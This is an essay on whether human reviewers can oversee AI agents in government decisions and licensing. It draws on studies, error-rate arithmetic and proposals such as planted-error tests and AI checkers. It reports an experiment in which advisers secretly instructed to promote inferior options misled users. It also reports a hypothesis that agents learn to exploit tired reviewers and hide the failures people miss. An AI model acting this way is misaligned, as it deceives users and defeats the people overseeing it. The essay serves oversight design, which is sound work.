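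Yet the professionals hardly followed the AI's advice. They agreed with it in 55% of cases, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, while choosing between two applicants at random would have produced 50% agreement. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's recommendation. The researchers therefore attribute the result to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than to automation bias.

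These overseers often disagreed with the AI, but the discrimination remained because their overrides didn't target it. An agency that counts overrides as proof of careful review could also miss discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

The setting was artificial, because participants saw only six attributes for each applicant, had no file to open, and never learned how their choices turned out. The models were also simple by current standards. But a later experiment at the University of Washington, with recommendations based on biases found in three common AI systems, also found that people's choices mirrored the bias. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview,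 and four of the five were equally qualified. Neither experiment measured how well people spot a factual error, such as a conviction recorded in the wrong file, which is easier to check than a bias spread across many choices.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud in benefit claims. The software compared what claimants had declared with what employers reported. If the records differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and gave them ten days to reply. If they didn't, the system could automatically determine that they had committed fraud, much as Robodebt led to debts for people who didn't respond. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state seized wages and tax refunds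 to collect it.

Staff took some part in about a third of the findings that the state later reviewed. Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, gives these error rates for 2013 to 2015:

| Who made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
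| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The effect of human review could be much larger than the halved error rate suggests, or close to zero. Suppose both groups started with the same mix, so that 85 of every 100 accusations were false. To bring the error rate down to 44% without dropping any true cases, staff would have had to reject about 73 of the 85 false ones. They would then have caught 86% of the false accusations, a far higher rate than the radiologists achieved, but nearly half of the people they found guilty would still have been innocent.

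But the agency didn't assign cases at random. Staff may have received cases with stronger evidence, so they could have had a lower error rate even if they approved every case. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from an interview to a click. The figures do show that adding people to a very inaccurate system didn't make it acceptable. About 9,900 people were falsely found to have committed fraud in cases where a state employee had taken some part.

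### When reviewers make good advice worse

A reviewer can add errors as well as remove them. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, d the share of its errors that she corrects, and f the share of its right answers that she spoils. Then:

error rate after review = p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × f

Review lowers the error rate only if p × d is larger than (1 − p) × f, where p is the AI's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and she corrects 70% of its errors, review helps as long as f is below about 3.7%. If a new version of the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.7%. A reviewer who reduced errors with the old version could therefore add errors with the new one, even if d and f stay the same.

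The formula counts every error equally, but a regulator shouldn't. If the reviewer holds back a sound information request, the case is delayed by a few days, but the guard loses his job if she wrongly releases a refusal. An agency can reasonably accept many errors of the first kind to prevent one of the second.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was small but statistically significant, at about 0.23 standard deviations. The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

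The losses came in decision tasks, such as judging whether an image was fake, while results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating text or images. Most regulatory review consists of making decisions. All of these experiments predate current AI models, which are more accurate, so the person is now more likely to be the weaker partner. Even the advantage in creative work may be fading. Fortune (2025) reported a study in which beauty ads made entirely by AI did better than those made by people and edited by AI.

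Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions for some cases and background information about the patient for others. The background information improved their diagnoses, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and treated them as independent of their own readings even though both were based on much of the same evidence. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, not to both together.

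A licensing reviewer could easily mistake her own check for independent confirmation of an AI agent's finding. If the agent finds no source for a valve's failure rate in the cooling chapter, and she finds none there either, she may feel that two checks have confirmed that the source is missing, even though it could be in the appendix, which neither of them has opened.

Dratsch's radiologists trusted the AI too much and Agarwal's trusted it too little, but the two findings are compatible. A reviewer can give too little weight to a system that is usually right and still follow it when it is wrong, especially if she cannot tell its correct answers from its errors.

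### Reviewers who add value

The best evidence that reviewers catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Green mentions this result only in passing, but it comes from real cases and errors that no researcher planted, which is rare in this literature.

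The staff had an advantage over the professionals in the hiring experiment. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds for doubting a score that didn't fit what they knew. But the study covers one office and one fault, and it compares staff decisions with corrected scores, which are only predictions of risk.

Judges vary widely in how well they override algorithms. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, which an average over all judges would have concealed. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less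 to striking events.

AI agents can also help reviewers with routine sorting. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort emails that users have reported as fraudulent. Compared with a control group that had no agent, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. The trial shows that the agent helps analysts, but it doesn't measure whether they catch the agent's errors.

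### Experts who adopt an agent's preferences

Newer studies test agents that do most of the work and argue for their conclusions. *Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. The specialists used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a realistic analysis (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026). A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or discontinue it.

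In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), analysts had to make four choices before their final recommendation. Each was between two defensible options, such as measuring success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin toss that the analysts didn't know about decided which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

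In the four analytical choices, they went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen if the agent favoured it. The effect on the final recommendation alone was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). But the coin flips for the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common one.

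Even analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect.

The analysts also gave a poor account of the agent's influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A court that looks for signs of thought in an official's written reasons would find them in answers like these, even though most repeated the agent's arguments.

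None of the options in the trial was wrong, so it does not show that experts miss errors. An analyst who sees two reasonable methods loses little by taking the one her assistant suggests. The cooperative was also imaginary, so the participants had no stake in it. The agent improved the work in other ways. 凤凰网 reports serious flaws of method or coding in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, while the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

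Regulators make many decisions on which reviewers can reasonably disagree, such as whether 10,000 simulated runs are enough to validate a fault detector, or whether a question needs a formal request. If 20 reviewers disagree, some applicants get a strict reviewer and others get a lenient one. If all 20 use the same agent and follow its preference 86% of the time, that preference becomes the agency's policy without any official having adopted it.

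Another experiment tested advice that really was bad. Sabour, Liu and colleagues published it in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises it. The researchers gave 233 people an AI adviser for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with a quarrel. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote an inferior option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer that option five- to eightfold, and in the financial decisions most people still called them helpful (87% for one version and 79% for the other). The participants were making personal choices and had no duty to check the advice, so officials might do better. But an agency can't rely on staff satisfaction as evidence that its tool is accurate.

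Reviewers should sometimes send a draft back because they can't tell whether it is right. AI advice seems to make them less likely to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice withheld judgment less often, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate. In one of its studies, higher stakes didn't significantly change the effect (p = 0.312). If this holds for officials, reminding them that a case is important won't be enough to get them to admit doubt.

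### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic designed Claude Code to ask users before taking actions that might do damage. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to the newsletter writer mvidmar (2026), who sees the approvals as habit rather than judgment. In August 2026, Anthropic made a mode that skips these requests the default on several subscription plans.

The 93% agreement rate is consistent with what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, but it doesn't prove it, because it doesn't show how many mistakes got through. To show fatigue, researchers would have to identify which requests were dangerous and find that the same user approves more of them after an hour of prompts than at the start.

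Regulatory messages also differ from coding prompts. A programmer may see dozens of requests an hour, each about a line or two of code, and can often reverse a mistake. The licensing reviewer in the earlier example had 15 formal requests a week, a rate at which fatigue seems much less likely.

### Does overseeing an agent wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues also claim that, over time, "oversight degrades the overseer." When an agent takes over a task, the person who used to do it gets less practice, becomes worse at recognising when the agent has done it badly, and starts to rely on signs that are easy to check. People take fluent writing or the presence of citations as evidence of accuracy. Experienced programmers assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, and that code is correct if it passes the tests.

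They then argue that if developers treat approvals as a measure of success, and tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, the agent will learn during training to write that way. Its summaries become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and reviewers look even less closely. The agent could also learn which failures people often miss. An agency would create this incentive if it judged its drafting agent by how often officials signed the drafts.

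Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. Much of the evidence for skill loss comes from programmers' accounts of their own boredom and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. The training loop is a plausible hypothesis that Mitchell and colleagues don't test. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. This explains why adapting may be harder, but not why people would fail to adapt.

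The evidence of skill loss is firmer in medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months.

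Losing expertise would matter for oversight, because expertise helps people recover when an agent goes wrong. In its Claude Code usage data, Anthropic found that people who knew the subject of the work succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. The ability to write code mattered less. Today's licensing reviewers learned their subject by writing evaluations and requests themselves. Someone who joins the agency now and only approves an agent's drafts may never learn where such drafts usually go wrong.

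### Why some reviewers do better than others

Much of the difference depends on whether the reviewer has information that the AI lacks. Allegheny's staff had heard the caller, and the best judges used facts that the algorithm didn't. In the European hiring experiment, the professionals saw the same six attributes that the generic models used. The fair models excluded two of these, gender and nationality, so the professionals had little legitimate basis for a better decision. A licensing reviewer who reads only the agent's summary is in the same position as the hiring professionals, but if she also reads the application, her position is closer to that of the Allegheny staff.

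Feedback helps people learn when to trust a tool, but several of these experiments gave none. Professionals in the European study complained in interviews that they couldn't tell whether they or the AI had been right. Regulators learn of some errors much sooner than others. If an agency sends a needless request, the applicant will soon point out that the answer is in the appendix, but if a reviewer accepts an inadequate safety analysis, the flaw may not show for 20 years, or ever. Reviewers could therefore become good at preventing needless questions while staying poor at noticing necessary questions that the agent failed to ask.

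Reviewers need time, but time doesn't seem to be enough. Nobody could check the guard's file in 20 seconds, but the analysts in the Anthropic trial worked with the agent for about an hour, understood the subject and still adopted its preferences. None of the experiments described here gave reviewers different amounts of time with the same errors, so an agency can't use them to work out how many minutes a formal request needs.

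A reviewer's own opinion can help or hinder her in catching an AI system's errors. The Dutch police followed advice that agreed with their intuition, which protects against surprising errors but not against familiar prejudices. Reviewers can also be easily talked out of an opinion they formed beforehand when the system is an agent that can respond with arguments, as in the Anthropic trial. An official can dismiss a risk score because it is only a number, but to reject an agent's advice she needs better reasons than the ones it gives.

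The AI's error rate affects review in two ways. If errors are common, as in Michigan, a reviewer can catch most of them and still miss many. If errors are rare, the reviewer gets little practice at finding them and has more chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one. This doesn't justify leaving an accurate agent unsupervised, because a rare error can still be serious. But a catch rate measured on one version of an agent may not hold for the next if the error rate changes.

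### Do the findings apply to expert regulators?

None of these studies tested licensing engineers on an agent's information requests, and there are good reasons to expect engineers to do better than the average participant. Engineers have days to review a request, while participants had minutes to make a decision. Engineers are also accountable for what they sign, and in the NRC's current process two branch chiefs must also approve each formal request. An applicant with lawyers will object to a bad request. Participants in most experiments had no colleagues to consult and no outside party who could object to their decisions.

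Other features of the work make errors harder to catch. An application can run to thousands of pages, whereas a mammogram fits on a screen, and the error may be on a page the agent never mentioned. Branch chiefs who approve the same draft one after another may each assume the other has checked it. Expertise gave only partial protection in the studies that tested it, since even the most experienced radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions.

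The radiologists are probably the closest match for a reviewer who checks an agent's conclusion against the same evidence the agent used. The earlier cost example assumed that licensing reviewers catch 70% of errors. If they caught 45%, as the most experienced radiologists did, the gate on a complex formal request would cost more than it saves, and only the request's binding effect would justify it. An agency can't know whether its own reviewers do better until it tests them.

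## What makes human review work at volume, and what could replace it?

Testing can show an agency how many errors its reviewers catch, but reviewers also need enough time to read the drafts. Dave and colleagues estimate that an AI agent would draft a complex information request in about an hour, and that a specialist would need at least three days to review it. Unreviewed drafts would soon accumulate. An agency can hire more reviewers, help them work better, or replace some individual approvals with another kind of check.

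### How fast can reviewers clear the queue?

The timeline model for the nuclear protocol has a simple equation for the wait at the human gate:

review time = the larger of (minimum time to review one draft) and (number of drafts ÷ drafts reviewed per day)

The minimum applies when there are few drafts, because even a reviewer with an empty queue needs time to read. When there are many, the second term is larger and the wait depends on staffing.

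Dave and colleagues apply the equation to a reactor review with 4,000 formal requests. The hardest are the novel requests, which concern first-of-a-kind methods. Agents could draft 252 of these in parallel, but specialists could review only three a day, so clearing the queue would take 84 days, compared with at least seven for a single draft. Simulations and handovers between the two organisations add 20 days. Another 39 novel requests depend on answers to earlier ones, in chains of six that take 162 days. The total is 266 days, or almost nine months, and six months of work before the application brings the projected review to 15 months.

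There are far more complex requests, which need deep engineering analysis by several branches. About 2,120 of them could go through in parallel. At 12.5 reviews a day, that queue takes 170 days, and the other steps bring the total to 245. The complex requests would therefore be finished three weeks before the novel ones and wouldn't delay the review. But that margin disappears if the reviewers slow down:

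| Complex drafts reviewed per day | Days to clear the queue | Projected length of the review |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 170 | 15 months |
| 10 | 212 | 15.6 months |
| 7.5 | 283 | 17.9 months |
| 6.25 | 339 | 19.8 months |

Only the rate of 12.5 a day is Dave and colleagues' own estimate. The other rows are not in their paper and come from putting slower rates into the same equations. At half the estimated pace, the review takes nearly 20 months, past the 18-month limit they use as a benchmark. They count the six months of preparation towards that limit. If the limit covers only the time after the firm applies, the half-pace review would meet it, at about 14 months.

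Review could realistically proceed at half pace. Dave and colleagues estimated the review rates from the NRC's overall capacity and did not time anyone doing the task. If each complex draft takes one specialist three full days, clearing 12.5 a day requires about 38 specialists. Three novel drafts a day, at seven days each, require another 21. If a second application of the same size shared those 59 people, the pace would halve for both.

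The model also assumes that specialists review drafts every day, since it converts days to months at 30 days per month. If they clear 12.5 drafts a day on weekdays only, the 170 days become 238 and the review takes more than 16 months.

Dave and colleagues argue that the 15-month projection holds however much of the labour AI takes over, because the delay comes from queues and handovers. But the projection holds only because they keep review rates fixed. In their pessimistic scenario, people do 47% of the work on a complex request, compared with 28% in the main scenario, but they still assume specialists clear 12.5 drafts a day.

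The equations also have no term for quality. If a manager brought a 20-month review back to 15 months by telling specialists to read twice as fast, the projected timeline would not reflect the errors they missed as a result.

### What does a reviewer need?

The reviewer needs the source documents as well as the agent's summary. In the valve case, only the unopened appendix showed that the request was unnecessary, so a longer explanation from the agent wouldn't have helped. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong and can anchor a reader to the agent's view.

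Software can do some of the checking before the draft reaches the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions. If the draft states that the application gives no source for a failure rate, but the log shows that the agent never opened three of the appendices, software can send the draft back automatically. It can also confirm that each cited regulation exists and the docket number is right. These checks don't require judgment, so automating them gives the reviewer more time for questions that require it.

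The reviewer should also form her own view before she sees the agent's, a practice Mitchell and colleagues call pre-commitment. She would read the cooling chapter, note what is missing and whether it deserves a formal request, and only then open the agent's draft. Her note gives the agency a record of how often the draft changes her mind, and later checks can show whether those changes were right.

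Experiments give this some support. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people decide before seeing an AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask to see it. When making choices about food, people using these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who were simply shown a suggestion with an explanation. Participants liked the more effective designs less.

Having reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer is probably weaker protection against an agent that can argue, as Anthropic's trial suggests. It also saves little time, because the reviewer still has to read everything from scratch. An agency could require it for novel requests and a random share of the rest.

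For other requests, a short question at the moment of approval would take less effort. Mitchell and colleagues give the example "what assumption does this approval rest on?" In the valve case, an honest answer would be that the approval assumes the agent read the whole application, which the reviewer could then check. Over hundreds of drafts, though, people may start pasting in the same answer.

A reviewer's time and authority depend on her employer. She must be able to refuse a draft because she can't tell whether it is right, without having to prove it wrong. An agency that requires a two-page justification to refuse a draft but only one click to approve it makes approval easier.

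Reviewers shouldn't be penalized for delay either. Mitchell and colleagues would remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from serving as a reviewer. In a licensing office, that could exclude a project manager whose bonus depends on meeting the 18-month limit. The limit would still apply, so when the queue grows too long, the agency can have its agents draft fewer questions, first dropping those that matter least to safety, before it asks people to read faster.

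Grouping drafts could also save time. If the reviewer gets all the requests about one cooling system together, she reads the chapter once and can see that three of them are for the same data. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of batch review for an agent's related actions. Batch review becomes dangerous if the screen also has a button to approve the whole batch.

Most of these measures are recommendations that haven't been tested in regulatory work. Mitchell and colleagues drew them from research on automation, cognition and interface design, and don't test them together. They argue for using several at once, partly because breaks, rotation and audits still work when reviewers no longer notice that they are tired. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help an agency that can't afford every measure decide which ones to fund.

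### Planted errors, override rates and rotation

An agency can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting faulty drafts in their queue. Staff write these drafts, such as a request for information that is already in an appendix, and mix them with real ones. Airports do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff watch. The software must block a planted draft from being sent, even if someone signs it.

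Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 14 out of 20, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If they catch 70 out of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%. In the earlier cost example, a gate on complex formal requests pays for itself when reviewers catch more than about 53% of errors. Catching 70 out of 100 would show that they meet this threshold, but catching 14 out of 20 would not, because that range extends below 53%.

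Reviewing a hundred extra drafts at 12.5 a day would take eight days. In the nuclear model, this wouldn't lengthen the projected review, because the complex requests would still be finished before the novel ones.

Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that staff think to plant. Reviewers who reliably spot a skipped appendix may still miss an unsuitable statistical method. Staff should copy errors that applicants and auditors have found in real messages, and change the set regularly. They should also count how many sound drafts reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected every draft would catch every planted error.

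Planted errors can also help explain a fall in override rates. Suppose reviewers rejected 12% of drafts in January and 4% in December. If they caught 70% of the planted errors in both months, the agent has probably improved, but if their catch rate fell from 70% to 40%, their attention has slipped.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether people spend longer on more complicated work. They add two new measures of their own. One tracks whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. The other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires, which could mean the agent is learning to exploit fatigue.

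Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all this is workplace surveillance. Managers may use the data to judge individual performance, which would make the figures less reliable. A reviewer who knows that her manager wants a 10% override rate can reject a few harmless drafts each week, or leave a file open over lunch if she knows that short reviews look bad. Mitchell and colleagues would respond to missed test errors with a break, a change of task or retraining, which gives staff less reason to game the test.

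Rotation moves people between tasks, or between work with an agent and the same work without one. It is meant to reduce fatigue and preserve the skills reviewers need to recognise a bad draft. If every reviewer spent one day in ten writing her own requests, the pace of review would fall by a tenth, and the nuclear model's projected review would take about nine days longer. That delay seems worthwhile if rotation prevents the loss of skill seen among the Polish endoscopists, but their study didn't test rotation, so the benefit is still a guess.

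### How many clean messages are enough?

For messages that go out without approval, an agency has to rely on samples. Suppose staff check 300 messages at random and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If 1% of messages contained errors, a sample of 300 would have none just under 5% of the time. If the agency finds no errors in 300 messages, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean messages gives the approximate limit, so 3,000 clean messages lower it to about 0.1%. The 20 clean releases that Kang's framework requires before a firm relaxes its oversight rule out only error rates above 14%. If the 300 messages contain a single error, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

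An agency that checks 10% of its 185 ungated messages a week needs about 16 weeks to reach a sample of 300. If the supplier updates the agent in week 12, the earlier messages are weak evidence of how the new version performs, and the count should start again. Agencies that expect frequent updates could check a larger share of messages in the first weeks after each update.

The calculation also assumes that the checkers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 70%, a clean sample of 300 shows that the rate is below 1.4%, not 1%. The sample must also be random and large enough for each group that matters. If only 15 of the 300 messages went to applicants with common names, the sample could miss an error rate of 18% among them. To show that the rate for that group is below 1%, the agency needs a clean sample of 300 messages from that group.

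An office that sends 185 messages a week would send about 96 faulty ones a year even at a 1% error rate. That may be tolerable for receipts and informal questions, which staff can correct. But it would be a weak reason to issue refusals without review, because the agency can estimate from a sample how often it wrongs people, but sampling doesn't help those whose cases nobody checked.

### Should the public approve the system first?

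Green thinks policymakers expect too much of individual reviewers, and he proposes institutional oversight in two steps. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public can then review that justification, and the agency can't adopt the algorithm without democratic approval.

Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency before anyone is harmed. Trials of Robodebt had already indicated that most of the planned debts would be inaccurate. Under the proposal, the department would have had to defend those results in public before sending any letters. US agencies under M-25-21 also write assessments in advance, but they mostly judge their own tools.

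Public approval is slow, though, and AI systems change quickly. Findings from a hearing on one version of an agent may have little bearing on the version in use a year later. Requiring a hearing for every update would stop agencies from fixing known faults. A workable compromise would be for the agency to repeat the planted-error tests and samples for each version, publish the results, and seek approval again only when it wants to use the agent for a new kind of decision or when the results get worse.

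Approving the system would not protect the security guard from a mistake in his own case either. A tool could match names correctly 99.9% of the time, pass public scrutiny and still confuse him with another man. He would need someone to look at his file, or at least an easy way to point out the mistake before the refusal takes effect.

### Accountability at the top

Financial regulators face a version of this problem with the banks they supervise. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop. The FSB coordinates national financial authorities, but its recommendations aren't binding.

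Firms have raised similar doubts. At three Bank of England roundtables in late 2025, participants from banks and insurers said that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop (Bank of England, 2026). They also thought that their usual way of validating models, which emphasises how inputs lead to outputs, would become unsustainable as agents spread. Several wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. However, firms have an obvious interest in avoiding the cost of individual checks.

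The Financial Stability Board (FSB)'s June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), allows both approaches. *AI in financial services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, explains that boards and senior managers remain ultimately accountable for how an institution adopts AI. The FSB report describes six forms of oversight, from a person approving every decision to high-level command of the system. They include a "kill switch" to stop the system at once and a way for people to contest its output. The choice should depend on factors such as the risk of the use and how much the system does by itself.

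In an agency that uses AI, it is practical to hold the head accountable because she, unlike a branch chief, can hire 20 more reviewers or cancel a contract with an unreliable supplier. If she has to answer for the error rate, she also has a reason to pay for the sampling needed to measure it.

But accountability after the event does little to help the guard, who loses his income long before a senior official has to explain why. A bank's board also answers to a regulator that can inspect and punish the bank. When the regulator itself uses the agent, courts, auditors and legislators have to oversee it, and they usually act later than a regulator would.

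The FSB still sees a role for individual approval. In October it called for more human oversight of agents and said that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Freshfields reports that some financial institutions already bar their agents from dealing with external systems without a person's approval. This restriction resembles a gate on outgoing messages, and it suggests that firms find approval most useful where an error would reach outside the firm.

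### Colleagues, developers and applicants

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends less on one person facing a machine than on relationships among people. She draws on research in radiology, policing, law and financial trading that found professionals build expertise through dealings with others. On this view, a reviewer's ability to catch an agent's errors depends partly on the people she works with and doesn't automatically transfer to another office.

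Banks discusses relations among the professionals who use AI, and their relations with its developers and with the people whom the decisions affect. A reviewer who doubts a failure rate might once have asked a colleague, who would have remembered the appendix. If an agent gives a confident answer, the reviewer has no reason to ask, and may also become less used to criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so.

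Based on her account, an agency could have its reviewers discuss a few difficult drafts together every week, including some that they approved and later regretted. Reviewers could also meet the developers regularly, so that when three people notice that the agent skips appendices, someone fixes the agent and reviewers don't have to keep catching the same fault. The agency could also give an applicant's engineers the name and telephone number of someone who works there.

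Relationships are hard to turn into a rule, however. A court can ask whether an official read a file, but would struggle to decide whether her office had a healthy culture of disagreement. Meetings also take reviewers away from the queue, and colleagues who learned the job from one another may share the same mistaken belief. Banks doesn't deny that system design matters, and her account is more useful for explaining why some reviewers succeed than for replacing their approval. It also gives a reason to be wary of efficiency plans that leave each reviewer alone with an agent.

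### AI that checks AI

Other AI systems could check the agent's work when there is too much for people to read. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the FSB's consultation as pointing towards this approach, because human review has limits at scale. Mitchell and colleagues mention "guardian agents" that instead watch how people and AI work together and raise an alert when oversight deteriorates.

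An AI checker could greatly shorten the nuclear queue. Suppose 5% of the 2,120 complex drafts, or 106, contain a serious error, and the checker flags 90% of these and 10% of the sound drafts. Specialists would then read about 297 drafts, which would take 24 days instead of 170.

Whether fewer faulty requests go out depends on how specialists use the time they save. If they read all 2,120 drafts and catch 70% of the errors, they let 32 faulty requests through. If they read only the flagged drafts and still catch 70%, they let 39 through, because the checker misses some errors and nobody reads those drafts. To get back to 32, they have to catch at least 78% of the errors in the flagged drafts, which they may well do with one-seventh as many drafts to read.

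The result is much worse if the agent and the checker share blind spots. Suppose half of the faulty drafts contain errors that neither system can recognise, perhaps because both use the same language model or search the same incomplete index. The checker then flags about 48 of the 106 faulty drafts, and the other 58 go out without a specialist reading them.

An agency can reduce this risk by using a different model for the checker and giving it the full application instead of the agent's summary. It can also plant errors to test the checker, as it does with human reviewers, and have specialists read a random sample of the drafts that the checker passed. It can't assume that two models from different companies will make different mistakes, since they may have been trained on much of the same data.

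For binding acts, it is safer to use an automated checker in addition to human approval than to use it to filter which drafts people see. Even then, reviewers may assume that someone has already checked a draft with no flag. A checker also doesn't count as human involvement under the ICO's draft criteria.

Some people expect better alignment, or training AI systems to do what people intend, to make all this checking unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated the capabilities this would require, and that tired reviewers' approvals are a weak basis for training. Their reply is persuasive about present systems, but it doesn't rule out an agent that eventually makes fewer mistakes than the official who checks it, at least on routine work.

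### Does the law need a human decision at all?

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), David Lehr and Cary Coglianese, an administrative law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that American agencies could let machine-learning systems make some decisions without breaking established legal principles.

Their argument addresses the usual legal objections. An agency that uses an algorithm hasn't given away its power, because officials choose the algorithm's goal. Due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures, doesn't always require a human decision-maker. Courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost. An accurate system can do well on that test. The agency can also give reasons by explaining the system's purpose, the data it uses and how staff tested it.

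That kind of explanation would be too general for the guard, who needs to know which conviction the software matched him to so that he can show it belongs to someone else. The argument also applies less well to an agent that reads a file and writes a refusal. Coglianese and Lehr wrote about algorithms that pursue a mathematically defined goal, such as predicting which factory is most likely to break a rule. The agent has no goal that simple, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the result.

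A defender of automation can reply that human decisions are opaque too. American courts seldom let anyone question an official about her thinking, and the official who refused the guard spent 20 seconds on his case. A fair comparison is between the automated system and the officials an agency actually has, not an ideal reviewer. If the system makes fewer errors, gives each person the facts it relied on and offers a quick appeal to someone with time to read the case, it could treat the guard better than that official did.

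Such a defence requires evidence of accuracy, which Michigan could not have provided for its fraud software. It also works only where the law does not already restrict automation or require human oversight. A German authority would still need a statute to fully automate a decision, and a US agency would still have to provide the oversight that M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI.
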